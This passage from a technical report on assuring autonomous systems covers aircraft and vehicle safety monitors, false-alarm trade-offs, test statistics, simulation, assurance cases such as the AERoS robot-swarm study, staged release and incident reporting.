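The stopping rule checks only the gap in front of one vehicle, and monitors on aircraft are usually just as narrow. A fuel system monitor, for example, compares that system's inputs and outputs with its requirements. Alves and colleagues propose pervasive monitoring, in which a separate function monitors the whole aircraft, the pilot's actions and the surroundings, and compares them with models of safe flight taken from regulations and handbooks. They propose this because a component that has learned its behaviour may have no conventional requirements to check it against, and because the pilot makes mistakes too.

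In a video of a prototype robot copilot, part of the robot's arm pushes the control yoke forward and turns it for four seconds as a side effect of an intended movement. Such a push can disconnect the autopilot. According to Alves and colleagues, at least two airliners have been lost after someone bumped the yoke and did this. A monitor that checked only whether the robot completed its task might miss the disconnection, while one that covered the whole aircraft could detect it.

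Pervasive monitoring needs all the data in one place, rather than many monitors spread through the aircraft. This is realistic on a large airliner, but on smaller aircraft or in a fleet of drones, engineers may have to use several local monitors, each with part of the data. These monitors can reach different conclusions if one detects an event that another misses.

Local monitors that can affect each other also need contracts, because they can do harm even when they respond in the same way. Suppose two drones each have a monitor that makes the drone climb if another comes within 50 metres. When the drones approach each other, both climb at the same rate and remain just as close. TCAS avoids this by coordinating its instructions to the two aircraft.

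### Missed dangers and false alarms

Alves and colleagues express the risk of a monitored aircraft, for each unit of time, with this formula:

risk ≤ c₁ × F × M + c₂ × A

F is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and automation, becomes unsafe. M is the probability that the monitor misses it, and A is the probability of a false alarm. c₁ is the penalty for a missed danger, and c₂ is the penalty for a false alarm.

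A missed danger could destroy the aircraft, so the probability of missing one should be about one in a billion per hour. If an aircraft with one pilot and a software copilot became unsafe ten times that often, the monitor would have to catch nine dangers in ten. Alves and colleagues think that is feasible, although they admit the figure is a guess. They also suggest allowing one false alarm per aircraft per year, or roughly one in 10,000 per hour.

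Even with that strict limit, these figures imply about 11,000 false alarms for every real one. The monitor would also detect less serious problems, which would improve the ratio, but a pilot might still fly for an entire career without a real alarm of the worst kind. The pilot may learn to ignore the alarm if it is only a warning, but if the monitor takes control instead, each false alarm causes an unnecessary manoeuvre.

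The formula multiplies F by M, which is valid only if the monitor and the aircraft fail independently. Suppose one danger in five comes from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, so the monitor misses all of these dangers. If it misses a tenth of the rest, it misses 28% of all dangers instead of 10%. Alves and colleagues therefore want the monitor to be physically separate from the rest of the automation and to have a different design.

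Using more monitors produces more false alarms. A hundred independent monitors, each with one false alarm every 10,000 hours, together produce one every 100 hours. Raising the alarm thresholds reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking had the same effect on the time available.

A monitor can also learn when to issue warnings. In the later work that Neogi and colleagues describe, the software copilot learned when a pilot wanted a warning about a sensor, and it gave fewer false alarms if it could learn different preferences for different phases of the flight. Its learning stabilised after about 35 trials with scripted answers, although the result depended on its starting values. With a real pilot, such a system could create a feedback loop, because a complacent pilot who dismisses good warnings would teach the copilot to give fewer of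 them.

### Lost performance and extra work

Cautious design makes vehicles slower. If engineers plan for a wet floor, a vehicle that can detect obstacles only 15 metres ahead has to slow from 10 to 8.1 m/s, even when the floor is dry. A less cautious design would have to measure how slippery the floor is, and its safety would depend on that measurement.

Monitors can pass a disturbance to one another. In a line of ten vehicles travelling at 10 m/s and 16 metres apart, the first could brake because of a false alarm. In about 0.6 seconds, the gap behind it would shrink to 15 metres, and the second vehicle's monitor would correctly apply the brakes. The same thing would happen to each vehicle in turn, so a single false alarm would stop all ten, even though only the first monitor made a mistake. Engineers who simulate the line with the monitors switched off will miss this effect.

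Monitoring also takes effort away from other work. Neogi and colleagues describe a simulated day of 60 flights by small drones delivering cookies. One drone had a weak battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight unless somebody noticed. The researchers varied who had which information and when the checks took place. Every arrangement either missed some faults or raised some false alarms, and the checks gave the team more tasks and more information to share.

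When the team was busy, battery checks happened too late to help. A late delivery has immediate consequences, but a missed check usually goes unnoticed because most batteries are fine. Airline crews guard against this by making monitoring an explicit duty, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that teams of people and drones may need a similar rule.

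## Testing, assurance cases and monitoring in service

After writing requirements and building monitors, engineers still have to run the finished system, first in tests and then in service, to find out how it behaves. A fleet that passes thousands of tests may fail often in daily use, because a record without failures rules out less than it seems to.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its runs, and no run affects another. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If that chance is below 5%, testers who see n successes can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies:

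(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, testers can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could still fail ten times a day. A single failure during the tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so the testers would need some 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

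The formula applies to independent runs, but runs on the same day share the same weather, traffic and power supply. If a fleet makes 3,000 clean deliveries over 30 days, it has had only 30 trials of any trigger that affects a whole day, such as a power cut. For those triggers, the bound is about one day in ten.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand failure-free trips by one robot in an empty corridor provide no evidence about two robots that meet there. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, opponents and teammates. A simulator that ran a thousand combinations a second would take almost 32 years to run a trillion.

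### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, so they have to choose. In automatic domain randomisation, software varies the surroundings, such as the light and terrain, and the machine itself, such as its sensor noise. This produces cases that a person might not think of, but most of the runs may test harmless ones.

Boundary search concentrates tests on the conditions where a system's behaviour changes. For example, the warehouse vehicle in the stopping rule needs 15 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose its testers know only that it hits an obstacle 12 metres ahead and stops in time for one 22 metres ahead. They test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten runs locate the boundary to within a centimetre, whereas testing every centimetre would take about 1,000 runs. However, this assumes that the vehicle is safe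 at every distance beyond the boundary. The search could miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of conditions surrounded by safe ones, such as the livelock of the two corridor robots, which occurs only if they arrive together.

Testers can also provoke failures. In failure path testing, they enter invalid data, cut the network or use up the memory, and check that the system responds in a controlled way. In adversarial testing, simulated opponents probe the system for weaknesses. To find failures that arise from interactions between machines, testers need to run these tests on several machines at once, since a robot that handles the loss of its own network connection may fail when its neighbours lose theirs too.

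Searching for failures turns up more of them than daily use would, so testers cannot read a failure rate directly from the results. They can correct for this if they know how often the provoked condition occurs in daily use. Suppose two robots reach a narrow stretch together in one trip in 1,000, and testers simulate only those meetings. If 20 of 200 meetings end in a livelock, the rate in daily use is 10% of one in 1,000, or one in 10,000 trips. With ordinary runs, testers would need about 30,000 trips without a livelock to rule out a rate that low. The estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-1,000 figure, which has to come from data on real corridors.

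A machine can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Harel and colleagues describe a factory vehicle that drives between two posts through a gap just wide enough for it. The vehicle may have misclassified one of the posts, even though it appears to have estimated the gap correctly. Harel and colleagues want test tools to report what the machine perceived as well as what it did, and the Department of Defense recommends building the ability to record this into the machine.

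### Where simulated people mislead

Simulating the people in a team is harder than simulating posts. The synthetic pilot in the drone experiment, for instance, did much worse with human partners than with simple software ones. A simulated operator usually does not get bored, lose trust or pick up a colleague's habits unless a programmer includes those effects.

A test can underestimate waiting times even if its simulated operator has the right average speed. Suppose requests for help arrive at random, one a minute on average, and the simulated operator takes exactly 50 seconds on each. Queueing theory gives an average wait of 125 seconds before the operator starts on a request. If real operators also average 50 seconds but vary widely, with many short answers and a few very long ones, the average wait can easily double to 250 seconds.

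Trials with real users in their workplaces can find problems that nobody thought to simulate. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions the developers had not known about. Developers of more successful medical systems had consulted repeatedly with the staff who would use them.

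But trials with people are small. If 40 operators each face one emergency and all respond in time, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 7%. The operators also know they are in a trial, so they may watch the machine more closely than they would after six uneventful months.

### Human readiness and the 2025 guidebook

The National Academies report, written mainly for the US Air Force, found that developers of AI systems often neglect established methods for designing systems around their users. Developers seldom study where and how people will use a system, and they have little guidance on testing a human-AI team at or beyond the limits of what its AI can handle.

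The committee named the people, the surroundings and the AI's blind spots as three sources of uncertainty in a human-autonomy team. One such blind spot led a Tesla to mistake the moon for a traffic light. The military's usual sequence of developmental tests followed by operational tests did not explicitly cover blind spots, and the committee thought the sequence unsuitable for software that changes constantly.

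It recommended testing with users before every update, since a small software change can have unexpected effects. Strictly, a clean record applies to only one version. A company that updates its software every month and can make 3,000 test runs a month will never get the bound below 1 in 1,000 for any version, unless it can show that the updates leave the tested behaviour unchanged.

Developers can use human readiness levels to track whether they have done this work. A 2021 American standard grades a system from 1 to 9 by how far its developers have got in designing and testing it for the people who will use it. Engineers already grade hardware and software similarly, with technology readiness levels. A hospital robot might have a high technology level because it drives reliably and a low human level because nobody has tried it with nurses. Comparing the two levels reveals this gap, but even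 a high human level does not guarantee that the nurses and the robot will work well together in an unfamiliar emergency.

Three years later, the Defense Department's guidebook recommended several changes of the kind the committee wanted. It covers only military systems and is not binding. It favours continuous evaluation over separate phases of testing, because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many serious failures are rare. It advises testers to help write the requirements, start with small experiments and build up to tests of the whole system. It also advises them to combine live tests with real people and equipment, virtual tests with real people in simulators, and constructive tests in which the people are simulated too.

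The tests should also suit the person's role. If the machine waits for the person's approval before acting, testers should check that its display allows an informed decision. If the person monitors the machine and can step in, testers should check that the machine detects anomalies and that the person can respond to its alerts in time.

The Department of Defense admits that its models and measures of how well people and machines work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Current measures rely on single-use test cases. Reaction times, accuracy and user questionnaires miss much of what happens in a team. The guidebook suggests also measuring whether team members understand the situation, know who has authority and share information in time. For example, mission scores alone did not reveal the synthetic pilot's poor coordination in the drone crews.

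The National Academies had found a similar gap. Researchers had well-tested measures of workload and situation awareness, but they did not know which of the many competing measures of trust, and of how well people understand an AI system, were reliable. Measures of how a team copes with the unexpected were at an early stage. According to the Defense Department, the problem was still unsolved in 2025.

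### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It brings together results that prove little separately. For a fleet of hospital robots, the main claim might be that they will not block an emergency route. Under it come smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A robot that breaks down can be pushed aside | Trials with nurses |
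| Two robots that meet do not get stuck | A model of every sequence up to a limit, and corridor tests |
| The whole fleet clears the corridors after a fire alarm | Simulations and one full drill |

The argument also has to state its assumptions, such as a maximum of 20 robots. If the hospital buys 30 more, the evidence from the trials with nurses may still apply, but the fleet may no longer find enough room to clear the corridors. According to *Assured Autonomy*, an assurance argument is useful only in the context it was written for and should change when that context changes.

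An assurance case can look stronger than it is if several pieces of evidence have the same source. A simulator's mistakes affect the simulation, a mathematical model fitted to that simulation and a report that summarises both. The assurance case, like the hazard analysis before it, also covers only interactions that somebody thought of.

### AERoS and the cloakroom robots

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts an assurance process for machine learning to robot swarms. Its example is a cloakroom where robots store and fetch coats at public events. Existing robot standards cover the safety of each robot, whereas AERoS starts from hazards of the whole swarm, such as a blocked fire exit. The process has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one when they find a problem.

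| Stage | What engineers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Identify the swarm's hazards and describe its surroundings | Safety requirements for the swarm |
| Requirements | Turn the hazards into measurable limits | Results of expert review and simulation |
| Data | Decide what each robot can know and how to test the swarm | Test environments and measures |
| Behaviour | Choose rules for single robots that produce the desired group behaviour | Design log and test results |
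| Verification | Check the behaviour against the limits | Verification log |
| Deployment | Install the behaviour in real robots and test again | List of expected gaps between tests and reality, and test results |

At each stage, the engineers add that stage's evidence to the assurance case. Some of the example limits address interactions, such as the requirement that fewer than five robots ask a trained worker for help at the same time. A limit like this would have drawn attention to the queue that formed when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

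Other limits are hard to test. The swarm must have fewer than one hard collision a day in normal operation, and a communications failure in a tenth of the robots must not raise that number by 0.1% or more. If the swarm averaged one hard collision every two days, testers would need about 16 million days under each condition to detect an increase that small.

The 2023 paper did not work through the whole process, but a later study tested two of the requirements. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used five robots and three coat carriers in a square arena 3.7 metres wide. The robots wandered at random until they found a carrier, then wandered until they could deliver it. No robot was allowed in a zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed in the buffer zone around it.

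The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built a mathematical model from the simulation data and checked it with software that explores every state. The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at every level. The table gives average times per trial.

| | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
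| One robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The largest relative difference, a factor of four, is in the measure that depends on two robots being in the same place. Simulations may therefore be least reliable for the interactions that matter most here, although with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

Five trials were enough to show that the swarm broke the rule. If the swarm had followed the rule in all five, the trials would have ruled out only failure rates above about 45%. The mathematical model adds less support than it seems to, because Abeywickrama and colleagues built it from the same simulations it appears to confirm.

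The broken rule is also a weak example of emergence. The forbidden zone takes up 11% of the floor, and the robots had no instruction to avoid it. If five robots moved at random without affecting each other, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds per trial. A test of one robot would have exposed the problem. The researchers suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to keep away from it.

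A better example came from the simple simulation, where the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles and each other than searching, collecting or delivering. The researchers warn that this could lead to livelock and plan to add random pauses, similar to the coin toss that frees the two corridor robots.

### Detecting behaviour that nobody specified

A monitor can easily check for a robot in a forbidden zone because someone has defined the zone, but a harmful pattern that nobody has described is much harder to detect. Harel and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that repeats its route so precisely that it wears out the grass. The vehicle breaks no rule, and a gardener would probably notice the damage before any software did.

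One proposal is to build monitors that would turn recordings into short descriptions of any behaviour that the specification does not require, forbid or allow. This is difficult because the software seems to need an adequate description of what counts as unexpected before it can pick out unexpected behaviour automatically.

Outlier detection doesn't need such a description because it looks for anything unusual. For example, it might flag every measurement more than three standard deviations from its average. But an interaction can be harmful while each machine's own measurements stay normal. A robot that backs out of a corridor six times in an hour may be operating normally, but two robots that back out at the same moment six times in a row are stuck.

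The monitor therefore has to compare measurements with one another, which produces many more false alarms. If measurements follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. Checking 100 measurements every hour then gives about six false alarms a day. Those 100 measurements form 4,950 pairs, and checking one statistic for each pair every hour would give about 320 false alarms a day.

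Harmful behaviour may also be normal for a system. If pricing agents have kept prices high from the start, a monitor has no change to detect. A monitor that updates its baseline every week can miss slow changes too. If delays grow by 1% a week, no single week looks unusual, but after a year they are 68% longer.

Another approach is to monitor results that people care about, such as late deliveries, the longest wait or the number of machines asking for help at once. Designers then don't have to foresee the cause of a problem, because a livelock, a power cut and a flooded street could all show up as late deliveries. One example is the cloakroom requirement that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area, although in a swarm of five this means none may. This approach does not identify the cause, and it misses any result that nobody measures, such as the worn grass.

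Researchers can monitor communication in mixed teams. The National Academies report a trend towards measuring who sends messages to whom, in or near real time, without analysing the content. A sudden change in this pattern could reveal a breakdown that no member has noticed. But the same change can have opposite causes. The human drone crews asked fewer questions as they learned what their colleagues needed, and a crew that had stopped cooperating might also ask fewer.

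### Staged release

In a staged release, a company puts a new system or update into a small part of the fleet and expands only if the results are good. This limits the harm from a fault that affects each machine separately. It works less well for problems caused by interactions between machines, which may appear only in a large fleet. A fleet of 1,000 cars has about 11,000 times as many possible pairs of cars as a trial fleet of ten. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, had caused no such trouble in smaller power cuts.

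Where the company puts the first machines also matters. Sending one robot to each of 100 hospitals would test them in many buildings but show nothing about what happens when robots meet, which the company could learn by sending all 100 to one hospital, though only for that building. To find both kinds of problem, the company needs to place one robot at some hospitals and several at others, and it needs a way to shut down the whole group at once.

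The company should decide in advance what would make it stop, for instance more than three robots waiting for help at once. Otherwise the people who want to expand will also be judging whether the results are good enough. Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to show up. A month without trouble rules out only triggers that occur on more than about one day in ten, so the company may have to simulate rare events such as an earthquake.

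### Incident reports and feedback into design

In the United States, the road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. Under the version of its Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflated. The order applies if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed over control just before impact, as Uber's did when its operator steered.

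A reporting rule based on crashes misses much undesired emergent behaviour. It would not cover most of the long stoppages in San Francisco, because a driverless car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything has not crashed. Crash reports also need to be considered relative to distance driven, since twenty crashes in one million miles is ten times the rate of twenty in ten million.

The National Academies proposed a broader collection of reports for AI systems. Users and supervisors would record any erroneous, unusual or unexpected behaviour, and someone would analyse the records regularly. It could include the worn grass and the blocked fire engine. Its counts would be harder to interpret, because reports may rise either because the system has got worse or because people have become more willing to report.

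Reports help only if somebody changes the design or the rules. A near miss had revealed the conflict between TCAS and air traffic control well before the Überlingen collision, but the international procedures changed only afterwards.

Engineers can make use of incident reports by turning each incident into a test that they repeat after every software change. However, a test that copies the incident too closely protects against only that incident. After the San Francisco power cut, for example, engineers could go beyond simulating dark traffic lights and simulate anything that makes hundreds of cars request help at once, including a flood or a failed mobile network.

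### Evidence that the practices work

Testing with real people and equipment in real workplaces is the best-supported practice. Such tests in the Thai clinics, with the drone crews and in the cloakroom exposed problems that earlier tests had missed or understated. Crash reporting also has some support. The US regulator's review of Autopilot crashes preceded Tesla's recall, although it is uncertain whether the recall solved the problem.

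Hazard analysis also appears to improve test plans. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case in which experts applied STPA to a drone controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the test flights. They found 50 safety-critical issues that the reviews had missed, including unclear handovers between person and machine, and the team made 49 changes to its test procedures. The case does not show how many accidents these changes prevented.

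Expert judgement is the main support for using human readiness levels, assurance cases, AERoS and staged release. These are reasonable ways to organise work, and some would be hard to test in a controlled experiment. The Defense Department does not claim that the methods in its guidebook are enough to guarantee success.

A project can estimate how many problems it has missed. Suppose two teams look for problems separately, one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so they have missed five. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that people who work separately often go wrong in the same places. The true number of missed problems is therefore probably more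 than five.
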